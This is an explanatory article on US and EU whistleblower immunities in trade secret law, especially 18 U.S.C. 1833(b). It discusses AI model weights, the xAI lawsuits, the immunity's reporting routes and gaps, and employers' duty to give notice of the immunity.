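# Whistleblower immunities in trade secret law and their limits

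## Why does reporting wrongdoing need an exception to trade secret law?

Trade secret law protects confidential business information that gives its holder an advantage over competitors. A company can sue a person who takes, uses or reveals such information without permission, and the state sometimes prosecutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Trade Secrets* lists the formula for Coca-Cola and Google's search algorithm among the well-known examples. Unlike a patent, a trade secret does not have to be registered or published, and its protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

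Employees often have to reveal confidential information to report misconduct. Two laws adopted in 2016 allow some of these disclosures. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) let trade secret owners sue in federal court, but it also created an immunity for certain confidential disclosures, now section 1833(b) of title 18 of the United States Code. Article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/943, lists cases in which a court must dismiss a trade secret claim. These exceptions were needed because the general rule protecting trade secrets is very broad.

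### What counts as a secret, and what the law forbids

Section 1839(3), in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), defines a trade secret under federal law. The definition covers financial, business, scientific, technical, economic and engineering information of every type and in any medium, if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The information must also have actual or potential independent economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Before 2016, the second condition referred to what "the public" knew. Congress replaced "the public" with people who could obtain economic value from the information. This change matters in specialist fields because, for example, a training technique familiar to every large AI laboratory is not a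 trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

Article 2 of the Trade Secrets Directive defines a trade secret in nearly the same way, with three conditions. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The person lawfully in control of it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Neither definition excludes evidence of wrongdoing.

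A trade secret owner can sue for misappropriation, which covers acquiring, using or disclosing a secret. Acquiring a secret is wrongful under section 1839(5) if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. An employee who learned a secret legitimately at work, under a duty to protect it, still commits misappropriation by using or disclosing it without the owner's consent. The definition applies regardless of the employee's motive, who receives the information or whether a competitor ever sees it. By itself, it therefore covers an engineer who sends a confidential test report to a regulator as well as one who sends it to a rival.

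That describes civil claims, in which the owner seeks damages or an injunction (a court order to stop). Federal prosecutors have been able to bring criminal charges since the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, but for the general theft offense the defendant must also have meant to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and have intended or known that this would injure the owner. Civil and criminal cases use the same definition of a trade secret, which the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for criminal juries in the western states, splits into elements. A sincere report to a regulator would be hard to fit into the theft offense, so a civil claim is the more immediate risk for most whistleblowers. The Trade Secrets Directive deals only with civil claims and leaves criminal penalties to the member states.

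### Code, weights and evaluation methods

The federal definition of a trade secret covers source code, since it lists "programs, or codes" among its examples. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, also fit the definition. They are technical information, they are expensive to produce, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, considers them very likely to be core trade secrets.

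Evaluation methods are the tests, prompts, scoring rules and procedures that a developer uses to measure what a model can do and how it behaves. The statutory list also includes "methods" and "procedures". Hattingh gives the example of a developer's highly efficient new safety test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise alone, so even a short description would reveal the secret. He also suggests that the mere fact that a company has reached or is pursuing a certain capability could qualify as a trade secret. If so, a warning that a laboratory has built something dangerous might itself disclose a trade secret.

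Information about an AI system is not automatically a trade secret. A developer gives up the secrecy of its weights if it posts them for anyone to download, and of its test if it describes it in a published paper. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* warns plaintiffs that some confidential information about an advanced AI system will not qualify. In March 2026, a federal judge refused a request from Elon Musk's AI company xAI to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. xAI had not shown that the law would affect any trade secrets, according to the case summary in Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals."

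This uncertainty is little comfort to an employee considering a report, who has to decide before a court has ruled on whether the information is protected. Hattingh points out that companies have an incentive to treat doubtful information as protected until a court rules otherwise.

### The xAI suits

AI companies do bring these claims. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued a former engineer named Xuechen Li in August 2025. (KQED reports that Musk folded xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July.) In its *Complaint* (2025), xAI claims trade secret protection for nearly everything it develops, including model weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts. It cites background checks, security training, disk encryption and a confidentiality agreement that every employee signs as reasonable secrecy measures. It alleges that Li copied files from his work laptop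 to personal storage on July 25, 2025, three days before he resigned, by which time he had accepted an offer from OpenAI. Besides misappropriation, the complaint includes claims for breach of contract, fraud and violation of a California computer-access statute.

Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order within a week. Her *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) barred Li from possessing, using or disclosing any of xAI's confidential information. It also barred him from generative AI work at any competitor until xAI had confirmed that its material was deleted. At the hearing, Li's lawyer objected that parts of such an order could force Li to incriminate himself in a potential criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).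 Li denies wrongdoing, and the suit was still going in June 2026 (Konduparty, 2026).

xAI's separate suit against OpenAI has gone badly. Lin dismissed it in February 2026 because, as Beck Reed Riden explains, xAI had described what its former employees did before they joined OpenAI and nothing that OpenAI itself did. She dismissed an amended version on June 15, this time without permission to try again, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). By then xAI's theory had shrunk to one event, a recruiting presentation in which Li allegedly revealed training techniques. Lin held that passively receiving a secret is not "acquisition." The ruling is a good illustration of how separate the three acts are: a person who volunteers an old employer's secrets may be liable for disclosing them while the listener is liable for nothing.

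On July 13, xAI gave notice of an appeal and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal fees. Both matters were pending in mid-July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI argues that it should receive the fees because xAI sued in bad faith, to discourage employees from joining a rival rather than to protect real secrets, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026).

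Neither of these is a whistleblower case. xAI accuses Li of taking its technology to a competitor. But the core of its complaint, that Li signed an agreement and copied confidential files to a personal account, would be much the same if the files had been meant for a regulator. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* cites Lex Machina figures showing that federal courts received 1,552 new trade secret cases across all industries in 2025, roughly 20% more than in 2024 and the most since the DTSA took effect. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* point to fierce competition for engineers and the scarcity of other intellectual property protection as reasons for the suits over AI.

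### Why protection from retaliation is not enough

Many statutes already forbid employers to punish workers who report certain kinds of misconduct. These anti-retaliation laws limit what an employer may do to the worker's job, which is different from immunity, which blocks liability for the disclosure itself. People easily confuse the two because the same person usually wants both.

In a 2026 lawsuit, a former xAI engineer claims that the company dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The central issue in such a case is why the employer fired the worker. Suppose a different engineer sends a state agency a report with a few hundred lines of source code attached. The law may well forbid her employer to fire her for it, but the employer can still sue her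 for disclosing the code. A rule about dismissals is no defense to that claim, so she needs one within trade secret law.

### American law before 2016

Judges had recognized such a defense, but only in outline. It was a limited privilege to disclose a trade secret when disclosure served an important public interest. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that summarizes judge-made law, described the privilege in comment c to section 40 of its Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition. Whether it applied depended on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person had obtained the information.

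Peter Menell, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called this test murky in a January 2016 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside*. Courts weigh the three factors case by case after the disclosure, and some factors are subjective, so an employee could not know beforehand whether the privilege would hold. An employee who gave documents only to the government, without leaking them to the public or harming the secret, could still face a suit for breach of a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which a person promises to keep specified information confidential. Asking a lawyer first cost money, and showing the lawyer the documents could itself create more exposure. Menell added that most potential whistleblowers had never heard of the privilege.

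Congress had partly addressed the problem in the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made an exception for reporting a suspected violation of law to a government body with authority over it. But this exception applied only to the Act's own chapter of the federal code, which was mainly about crimes. Section 1838 of the same chapter, as printed in the United States Code (2011), preserved every other civil and criminal remedy for misappropriation, including those under state law. At the time, nearly all private trade secret suits were brought under state law. A person could therefore report a fraud to the right agency, be safe from federal prosecution for trade secret theft, and still face a civil suit from the company.

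Menell wrote that a growing number of companies had noticed the opening and were suing whistleblowers, and their lawyers, over NDAs. He gave no count, so the size of the trend is hard to judge. The best-known example from the period is Theranos, the blood-testing startup whose claims about its technology collapsed after a former employee came forward. *Secrets, Lies, and Lessons from the Theranos Scandal* (2021), an article in the *Hastings Law Journal*, describes a company that pressed staff hard to sign NDAs, enforced them aggressively and used intimidation to avoid exposure. Whistleblowers had some protection under retaliation statutes, trade secret law and contract law, but according to the article, these protections were neither easy to use nor certain. The Theranos employee spoke up anyway, but people whom such agreements do silence are much harder to study.

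### Menell's proposal and the Leahy–Grassley amendment

Menell proposed replacing the balancing test with a fixed exception, which he called a sealed disclosure or trusted intermediary exception. A person would face no trade secret liability for passing information in confidence to a government official, or for using it in a lawsuit over retaliation. Lawyers who advised whistleblowers or carried evidence to the government would have the same protection. He also wanted NDAs to mention the exception prominently, so that employees would learn of it from the document most likely to deter them from reporting.

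Trade secret law protects information that loses its value when competitors learn it. Disclosure to an official or a lawyer who keeps the secret confidential does not cause that loss. Menell noted that both already have strong reasons to keep it confidential, because federal employees are accountable for unauthorized disclosure of trade secrets, and attorneys owe duties of confidence and routinely handle sensitive material. On this view, the owner loses only the ability to hide a violation, which the law never meant to protect. Menell weighed that loss against the cost of undetected fraud, citing Bernard Madoff's roughly $50 billion Ponzi scheme.

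Madoff is an awkward example, though, because Harry Markopolos, an outside investigator, had reported his suspicions to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the agency declined to act. Menell replies in a footnote that concrete evidence from an insider would have had a far better chance of stopping the scheme early. That may be right, but an exception that covers only disclosures to officials, lawyers and courts is worth less when the official does nothing, and it does not protect someone who then goes to a journalist. Menell's full article, *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017), takes up this difficulty, with one section on intermediaries who prove untrustworthy and another on leaks.

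Congress was already considering S. 1890, a bill with support from both parties to create a federal civil claim for trade secret owners, when congressional staff working on the bill noticed an early draft of Menell's article. Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley then proposed an amendment that replaced the 1996 reporting exception with an immunity from criminal and civil liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law." The immunity covered certain confidential disclosures to officials or attorneys, and court filings made under seal, meaning closed to the public. The amendment also required employers to give notice of the immunity. Menell writes that the resulting section 7 of the DTSA implements his proposals.

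The new provision was stricter than the old one in requiring reports to be confidential, but it was wider in most other respects. The recipient no longer had to be a body with authority over the violation, and lawyers now counted as recipients. The amendment also made section 1838, the clause that had preserved state remedies, subject to the new immunity. Without that change, a company might have argued that its state-law claim survived. The immunity paragraph passed in the senators' exact words, based on a comparison with the enacted text published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. It became law on May 11, 2016.

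## What does the United States immunity cover?

Section 1833(b) lets a person reveal a trade secret without liability under trade secret law in three situations: a confidential report to an official or a lawyer, a court filing under seal, and a lawsuit over retaliation. A disclosure has to meet the conditions for only one of them. The original wording, in Section 7 of the U.S. Congress's *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), had not changed by April 2026, the date of the version in PolicyRisk's *Exceptions to Prohibitions*.

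| Route | Who can use it | Who can receive the secret | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report, (b)(1)(A) | Any individual | A federal, state or local official, or an attorney | In confidence, and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law |
| Sealed filing, (b)(1)(B) | Any individual | The court or other body hearing the case | Filing under seal |
| Retaliation lawsuit, (b)(2) | An individual suing an employer for retaliation over a report | The individual's own attorney, and the court | Sealed documents, and no other disclosure without a court order |

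Suppose a chemist works for a company that makes nonstick coatings for cookware. She mixes the coating, so she knows its recipe, which is a trade secret. She suspects that the plant is discharging one of the ingredients, a solvent, into a river without the permit that state law requires. Nobody outside the company knows that the coating contains this solvent, so she cannot explain her suspicion without revealing part of the recipe.

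### Who is immune, and from what

The immunity belongs to an "individual." The same chapter of the U.S. Code sets separate fines for an "organization" that steals trade secrets, so "individual" most naturally means a human being. An advocacy group could not claim the immunity in its own name, although a member of its staff could. The person does not have to be an employee. The chemist qualifies, and so would a supplier who had learned the recipe or a lawyer who took her evidence to the state. The subsection defines "employee" to include contractors and consultants, but that definition matters mainly for the employer's duty to give notice of the immunity.

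The immunity covers criminal and civil liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law." That includes the federal civil claim, the federal theft offenses and the state statutes under which companies mostly sued before 2016. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016* (2016), 47 states and the District of Columbia had by then adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law.

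The same report could mislead a reader by saying that the Act leaves state trade secret laws unaffected. That remark concerns section 2, which created the federal civil claim and has its own clause against overriding other law, but the immunity is in section 7. The Congressional Budget Office, whose cost estimate the committee printed with its report, concluded that the bill would override state law on liability for disclosures to officials. The enacted text supports that reading, so the chemist's employer cannot avoid the immunity by suing under a state statute.

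A company might get around the immunity by suing a whistleblower under something other than trade secret law, such as a contract she signed. Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers* (2016), a blog post by an opponent of the Act, pointed out that companies also claim secrecy for "confidential" or "proprietary" information, which the immunity does not mention.

The section provides that a person "shall not be held" liable, which does not quite rule out a lawsuit against her. Peter Menell, whose article led to the provision, argues in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that an immunity should end a case before litigation begins, because the cost of defending a lawsuit is enough to keep people quiet. Section 1833(a), as amended in 2016, gives his argument some support. It provides that the federal chapter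 does not "create a private right of action for" a disclosure that meets the conditions of subsection (b). On that wording, the company has no federal claim to bring. Not every court has accepted Menell's view.

Subsection (b)(1) mentions disclosure but not acquisition or use, the other two acts that trade secret law forbids. This limit does not affect the chemist as long as she discloses only what she learned by doing her job. If she guesses a manager's password to get the waste records, paragraph (b)(5) preserves liability for that act. It provides that the subsection does not authorize an act "otherwise prohibited by law," and gives unlawful access to material as its example. The committee's report also distinguishes the act of disclosure from the way a person got hold of the material.

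A Freedom to Tinker post raised the concern that (b)(5) could cancel the immunity entirely, because an employer might write an agreement restricting access to its information and then treat any whistleblower as having broken it. But the post quotes (b)(5) without its opening words, "Except as expressly provided for under this subsection." Because of those words, a company cannot argue that trade secret law prohibits the chemist's report and that (b)(5) therefore removes her immunity. The concern is more justified for steps taken before a report, such as copying files.

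### The confidential report

The first route is the one most whistleblowers would use, and it has the most conditions.

The disclosure must be "in confidence," which the statute does not define. The chemist clearly meets this condition if she sees a state environmental inspector in private and tells him that the recipe is secret. She would fail it by reading out the ingredients at a public hearing, even with the inspector in the room, or by posting the recipe in a comment on the agency's public website. An ordinary email to the inspector is probably confidential, and marking it as containing trade secrets removes most of the doubt. The condition applies to how she makes the disclosure, so she should not lose her immunity if the inspector later leaks the recipe.

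A whistleblower can disclose the trade secret to any "Federal, State, or local government official." The official no longer needs authority over the violation, so a whistleblower who picks the wrong agency or goes to the local police is still covered. This helps people who do not know which of several regulators is responsible.

The chemist can reach the official "either directly or indirectly," for example through her lawyer. Whether a union representative or a friend could pass the information on is less clear, because the statute does not list permitted messengers. The company would argue that the friend is himself a recipient, and is neither an official nor an attorney. The chemist could answer that "indirectly" has no meaning unless somebody else can carry the message. Her answer is good if the friend only delivers a sealed envelope, but poor if the messenger is a journalist who asks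 the agency for comment and then publishes, because that disclosure is not confidential.

The other permitted recipient is "an attorney." Under paragraph (b)(1), the attorney need not represent the chemist or specialize in whistleblowing, but the retaliation route in (b)(2) refers to "the attorney of the individual."

The purpose of the disclosure must be "reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law." Because "investigating" is included, the immunity covers someone who is not yet sure the law was broken. The chemist may show a lawyer the recipe and the waste records to find out whether the discharge needs a permit. The word also fits an employee who answers an inspector's questions but did not volunteer any information.

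Because a "suspected" violation is enough, the chemist keeps her immunity even if it turns out that the state had issued the permit. The statute does not require her suspicion to be reasonable, although it would be harder to believe that she really held a far-fetched one. It also does not limit "law" to particular subjects, such as fraud or pollution. In *Christian v. Lannett* (2018), described in Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers*, a federal court applied the immunity to a former employee's own discrimination claims. But the suspected violation must be of some law, so a breach of the company's code of ethics would not count by itself. Freedom to Tinker observed that the provision does not protect a person who wants to show that the law itself is mistaken. If the solvent were harmful but legal to discharge, the chemist would have no violation to report.

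Finally, she must make the disclosure "solely" for that purpose. Read strictly, the word could exclude many people, including the chemist if she is angry with her manager or hopes for a reward. Menell points out that the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers, and that the securities regulators' programs also pay. If hoping for payment counted as a second purpose, the immunity would not protect people whom Congress pays to come forward. A more sensible reading takes "purpose" to mean what the disclosure is supposed to accomplish, not the feelings behind it. On this reading, the immunity covers the angry chemist, but it would not if she sent the recipe to an official who also ran a rival cookware firm, partly so that he could copy it.

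As worded, the test applies to each disclosure separately. Suppose a whistleblower gives her company's secret recipe to an inspector in January and to a competitor in March. The immunity doesn't cover the March disclosure. She should still be protected for the January one if reporting was its only purpose, though the company would use the later disclosure as evidence of her purpose in making the earlier one. Courts must decide how much a whistleblower has to prove about purpose, and when.

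### Sealed filings and retaliation lawsuits

Under (b)(1)(B), a person may put a trade secret in a complaint or other document that she files in a lawsuit or other proceeding, if she files it under seal. The filing does not have to pass the "solely" test or involve a suspected violation of law.

For example, Menell explains that the False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf by filing a sealed complaint, which the defendant does not receive while the government investigates. If the coating company sold cookware to the army and lied in its contract about complying with environmental law, the chemist might sue this way and include the recipe in the complaint.

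This route protects the chemist only if she files the recipe under seal from the start. Filing it openly and asking the court to seal it the next morning does not qualify, and a press release about the lawsuit is not a filing. The meaning of "other proceeding" is also somewhat uncertain. The Senate committee's summary refers to a "judicial proceeding," but the statute's wording, which takes priority, is broader and could include a hearing before an agency or a private arbitrator. However, an arbitrator may have no formal procedure for sealing a document, and it is unclear whether a promise of confidentiality would be enough.

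The retaliation route has a narrower purpose. Suppose the company fires the chemist over her report, and she sues. She may need the recipe again to show that her report was genuine and that the company had a reason to silence her. Paragraph (b)(2) allows her to disclose it to her attorney and to "use the trade secret information in the court proceeding." This is the only place where the immunity mentions use. She must file any document containing the secret under seal, and she must not disclose the secret except under a court order. Read literally, that last condition would forbid her to tell her attorney, which the same sentence allows, so it must mean that she may not disclose the secret to anyone else.

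Several people with real grievances fall outside (b)(2). It covers a person who "files a lawsuit," so an employee who is still deciding whether to sue has to rely on the first route when she consults a lawyer. That should usually work, because retaliation is often illegal itself. The lawsuit must also be about retaliation for reporting a suspected violation, so (b)(2) does not cover a worker who was fired for refusing to pour the solvent into the river but had reported nothing. And an employee whose contract sends disputes to private arbitration may never reach a "court proceeding." The fired worker and the employee bound to arbitration may still be able to use a confidential report or a sealed filing, since the three routes overlap.

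### Who is outside the immunity

The most important omission from the immunity is disclosure to journalists. Freedom to Tinker objected that the press is often the first or only way for the public to learn what happens inside a powerful institution, and that the provision assumes officials will want the information and act on it. In a footnote, the Senate committee wrote that courts should apply the Act consistently with *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a 2001 Supreme Court decision that protects the press when it publishes information on a matter of public concern that somebody else obtained illegally. That decision may protect a reporter who prints the name of the solvent, but it does not give the chemist immunity for telling the reporter.

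She has no immunity for telling the public directly either. Posting the recipe online would destroy the trade secret, which is the harm Menell designed the provision to avoid.

Colleagues are not on the list of recipients, but the chemist may not need immunity to talk to some of them. If another chemist already works with the recipe, the company has presumably consented to the two discussing it, and disclosure with consent is not misappropriation. She takes a risk if she tells a friend in the marketing department.

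The statute also does not cover disclosures to an environmental group. A lawyer employed by the group is still "an attorney," so the chemist could consult that lawyer in confidence about whether the company is breaking the law. But the lawyer could not pass the recipe to the group's campaigners.

Section 1833(b) covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, so it does not protect the chemist if the company runs a second plant in Germany and she writes to the German regulator. Section 1831 also makes it a crime to take or send a trade secret without authorization while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. According to a 1996 U.S. House of Representatives report on an early draft of the offense, the "benefit" could be reputational, strategic or tactical and did not have to be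 economic. A prosecution over a pollution report seems very unlikely. In the Congressional Record's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996), the bill's managers wrote that prosecutors should keep to the main purpose of the offense, which they took to be combating spying that a foreign government sponsors or coordinates. But that statement only describes how prosecutors ought to behave, so the chemist cannot rely on it as she could on an immunity.

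If the immunity does not cover a person, the company must still prove that the information was a trade secret and that she misappropriated it. The 2016 Act did not mention the older privilege for disclosures in the public interest, so a court might still apply it, although Menell complained that the privilege was uncertain.

### Members of Congress, company lawyers and contractors

A member of Congress is a federal official in the ordinary sense of the words, and the statute does not limit "official" to the executive branch. A company might still argue from the legislative history that Congress deliberately left itself out. The U.S. Senate's *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* (1996), a version of the bill that passed the Senate that September, had exceptions that expressly named Congress as a place to report, but the version that became law the next month referred only to a "governmental entity."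 The change is weak evidence, since "governmental entity" may have been a shorter phrase that included Congress, and the 2016 amendment used new words.

The bigger difficulty with Congress is confidentiality. A senator could read the recipe aloud in the chamber, because the Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted for what they say in debate. The chemist's disclosure to the senator might still have been "in confidence" if she asked for secrecy and had reason to expect it. A private meeting with committee staff who investigate pollution would be much safer than a letter to a senator who has promised to publish whatever people send.

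Company lawyers are attorneys, so a report to in-house counsel satisfies the text. The chemist hardly needs immunity for it, because she is giving the company's secret to its own representative. She may not realize that the lawyer owes a duty of confidentiality to the company and can tell her managers what she said. An in-house lawyer who becomes the whistleblower is an "individual" and can claim the immunity against a trade secret suit. But his professional duty to keep a client's confidences is not trade secret law, and section 1833(b) does not remove it.

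Agencies often hire outside laboratories and consultants to examine evidence, and these contractors may not count as "officials." If the inspector asks the chemist to send a sample of the coating to an outside laboratory, she can argue that she is disclosing the recipe to the inspector "indirectly," and her argument would be strong if the request was in writing. It is weaker if she approaches the laboratory on her own because she has heard that it works for the state. It is safer for her to give everything to a government employee and let the agency pass it on.

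### What changed from the old exception

Paragraph (2) of section 1833 in the 1996 Act, which Congress later replaced, made an exception for reports to a government body with authority over the violation. It did not cover disclosures to a lawyer or in a sealed complaint, and it would have left the chemist open to a suit under state law.

The 1996 exception was broader in some ways, however. It did not require confidentiality, so the chemist could have named the solvent at a public hearing of the state's environmental agency. It did not require reporting to be her only purpose. It was not limited to individuals, so an environmental group could have relied on it. Congress removed the exception when it added the immunity, and a federal prosecutor could now in theory charge someone over a report that the 1996 wording would have allowed.

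Whistleblowers lost little in practice by giving up an exception to the ordinary theft offense, because that offense is unlikely to cover a sincere report. The House report of 1996 explained that prosecutors could not use the draft provision against a person who disclosed a secret without intending anyone to benefit economically. In exchange for the exception, whistleblowers received protection from the civil suits that companies were actually bringing.

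### What keeps the secret safe afterwards

The immunity rests on Menell's assumption that officials and attorneys will keep what they learn confidential. The rules that require them to do so differ in strength.

An attorney owes a duty of confidentiality to a client, and generally also to a person who is only seeking advice. That duty protects the chemist more than the company, since a client can usually release her lawyer from it. Trade secret law also protects the company, because the 2016 definition of misappropriation includes disclosing a secret that one knows came from a person who owed its owner a duty of secrecy. The chemist owed the company such a duty and her lawyer knows it, so the company can sue the lawyer for passing the recipe to a newspaper, even if the chemist agreed to the disclosure.

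The main rule for federal officials is section 1905 of the same title of the U.S. Code, known as the Trade Secrets Act. Under it, a federal officer or employee commits a crime by revealing trade secrets learned on the job "to any extent not authorized by law." The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the official must also lose the job. The section also covers a few outsiders, such as private-sector employees formally assigned to an agency, but it does not mention ordinary contractors. An archived Department of Justice manual, *Protection Of Government Property*, adds that prosecutors must prove the official knew the information was confidential, meaning that a policy, regulation or law forbade its disclosure. Labeling the chemist's recipe could also help prove that knowledge.

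The words "not authorized by law" leave a sizable exception, because other statutes authorize some agencies to release secrets. How safe a secret is therefore depends partly on which agency the whistleblower chooses. The law firm Baker Botts' *When Algorithms Meet Regulators* notes that the National Transportation Safety Board may publish accident data that includes trade secrets, and that the Environmental Protection Agency may reveal pesticide formulas. It adds that the law restricts the Federal Trade Commission from disclosing trade secrets and bars the Food and Drug Administration from revealing methods of producing drugs.

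Scholars disagree about how large this exception is. According to Written Description (2022), a blog on intellectual property law, most people assume that agencies generally cannot disclose secrets that companies gave them in confidence. Christopher Morten of Columbia Law School argues that agencies have more power to disclose them, in an article the blog calls "ultimately compelling". If Morten is right, Menell's trusted intermediaries are somewhat less bound to silence than the immunity's designers assumed.

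The leading Supreme Court case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), does not settle the point for whistleblowers. Baker Botts reads it to mean that a company cannot reasonably expect secrecy when the law clearly allows an agency to disclose what it receives. But Monsanto submitted its own data in return for permission to sell pesticides. The coating company did not choose to give the state its recipe and may not know that the state has it. It has had no chance to mark the pages as confidential or ask for assurances.

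Competitors, like anyone else, may also request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but one of its exemptions allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier to establish that commercial information is confidential. Baker Botts explains that a company no longer has to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential if its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

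Suppose the chemist had reported to the federal Environmental Protection Agency and a rival cookware maker then requested the file. The company has always kept the recipe private, but any assurance of privacy from the agency would have gone to the chemist rather than the company, which does not fit the test neatly. The agency could avoid this problem by treating the recipe as a trade secret, which the exemption lists separately. The exemption permits the agency to refuse the request but does not require it to, while section 1905 can make it a crime for an official to release the recipe. The Senate committee noted that the 2016 Act does not affect disclosures that FOIA otherwise allows.

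The inspector in the example works for a state, so neither section 1905 nor FOIA applies to him. That state's secrecy and public-records laws determine whether he may reveal the recipe and whether the rival can obtain it by request.

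## What must employers tell workers about the immunity?

Section 1833(b)(3) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires employers to give notice of the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves out the notice may win less money in court.

The immunity does not depend on the notice, because paragraph (b)(1), which grants the immunity, does not require the employer to have told anyone about it. If the chemist's contract never mentions section 1833(b), she is still immune when she reports the solvent to the state inspector in confidence. A notice would not add to her protection, since she would still have to meet the statute's conditions.

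### Which contracts need the notice

The notice duty covers any contract with an employee that governs the use of trade secrets "or other confidential information," whatever the contract is called. An employment contract with a secrecy clause needs the notice, as does a separate NDA. So does a severance agreement or a grant of stock options if it restricts what the worker may do with confidential information. An employer has no duty to notify a worker who never signed such an agreement.

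Individual contractors and consultants must get the notice too, since they count as employees under paragraph (b)(4). They often see the same secrets as the staff and sign the same forms. In *ChargePoint, Inc. v. Claborne*, a 2022 case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the consultant Overton Claborne had signed ChargePoint's standard confidentiality agreement for employees. His own business, Overton Instruments, was also a ChargePoint vendor and signed a separate NDA. Claborne's personal agreement is the kind that needs a notice, but the vendor NDA probably doesn't need one because the other party is a business. A consultant who works only through her own company might therefore never see a notice, although she would have the same immunity as anyone else.

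Contracts made on or before May 11, 2016, the day the DTSA became law, are exempt unless the parties have updated them since. The statute does not define "updated." If the chemist signed her contract in 2014 and the company amended it in 2019 only to raise her salary, she could argue that the contract now needs a notice. The company would reply that only a change to the secrecy terms should count. The exemption hardly matters for AI companies, because most of them, including Anthropic and xAI, were founded after May 2016.

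A worker may sign several agreements, and the duty applies to each. But only an employee "to whom notice was not provided" benefits from the penalty. Suppose the chemist's 2020 contract contains the notice but her 2024 severance agreement does not. The company has broken the rule, but it can argue that the penalty does not apply because it notified her in 2020.

### What counts as a notice

The statute does not prescribe any wording. In July 2016, the employment law firm Fisher Phillips suggested a short clause in *New Federal Trade Secret Statute Requires Important Updates to Contracts and Policies*. In the clause, the employee acknowledges that she may disclose trade secrets to an official or an attorney, and use them in certain court proceedings, "without fear of prosecution or liability" if she acts consistently with section 1833. The firm expected courts to decide over the years how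 much wording is enough, and advised that a more detailed notice is more likely to suffice.

More detail would also help the worker. The short clause omits the confidentiality and sealing requirements, so an employee who relied on it without looking up the statute could lose her immunity. *Want to Protect Your Trade Secrets?* (2019), by another law firm, BCLP, offers a model clause that avoids this problem by reproducing the statute's text. The clause also states that nothing in the agreement, or in any other agreement or company policy, is meant to conflict with the immunity.

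Under paragraph (b)(3)(B), an employer can also comply by referring in the contract to a policy document that it has given the employee and that sets out its "reporting policy for a suspected violation of law." The contract itself then doesn't have to describe the immunity. The coating company could add one sentence to the chemist's contract pointing her to its compliance handbook, as long as she has received the handbook.

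Under a literal reading of the statute, an employer can comply by referring workers to a policy document that doesn't mention the immunity. The document must contain the company's reporting policy, but that policy could consist of a hotline number and a request to speak to a manager first. A court might reject such a policy because the statute requires notice "of the immunity," and a document that omits the immunity gives no notice of it. The company would answer that the statute treats an employer with this kind of cross-reference as being "in compliance." The text supports the company's position, although the purpose of the rule favors the worker. A cautious employer would avoid the dispute by describing the immunity in the policy.

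### What an employer loses by giving no notice

The penalty affects exemplary damages and the owner's legal fees, two of the remedies that the U.S. Congress created for trade secret owners in 2016. A court may award either if the defendant misappropriated the secret "willfully and maliciously." Exemplary damages are extra damages meant to punish, and they can be up to twice the ordinary damages.

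Suppose one of the chemist's colleagues sells the coating recipe to a rival cookware maker, and a court finds that he acted willfully and maliciously. It sets the company's ordinary damages at $10 million.

| Remedy | Company gave notice | Company gave no notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $10 million | $10 million |
| Exemplary damages under the DTSA | Up to $20 million | None |
| Attorney fees under the DTSA | Possible | None |
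| Injunction | Possible | Possible |
| Exemplary damages and fees under state law | Possible in most states | Probably still possible |

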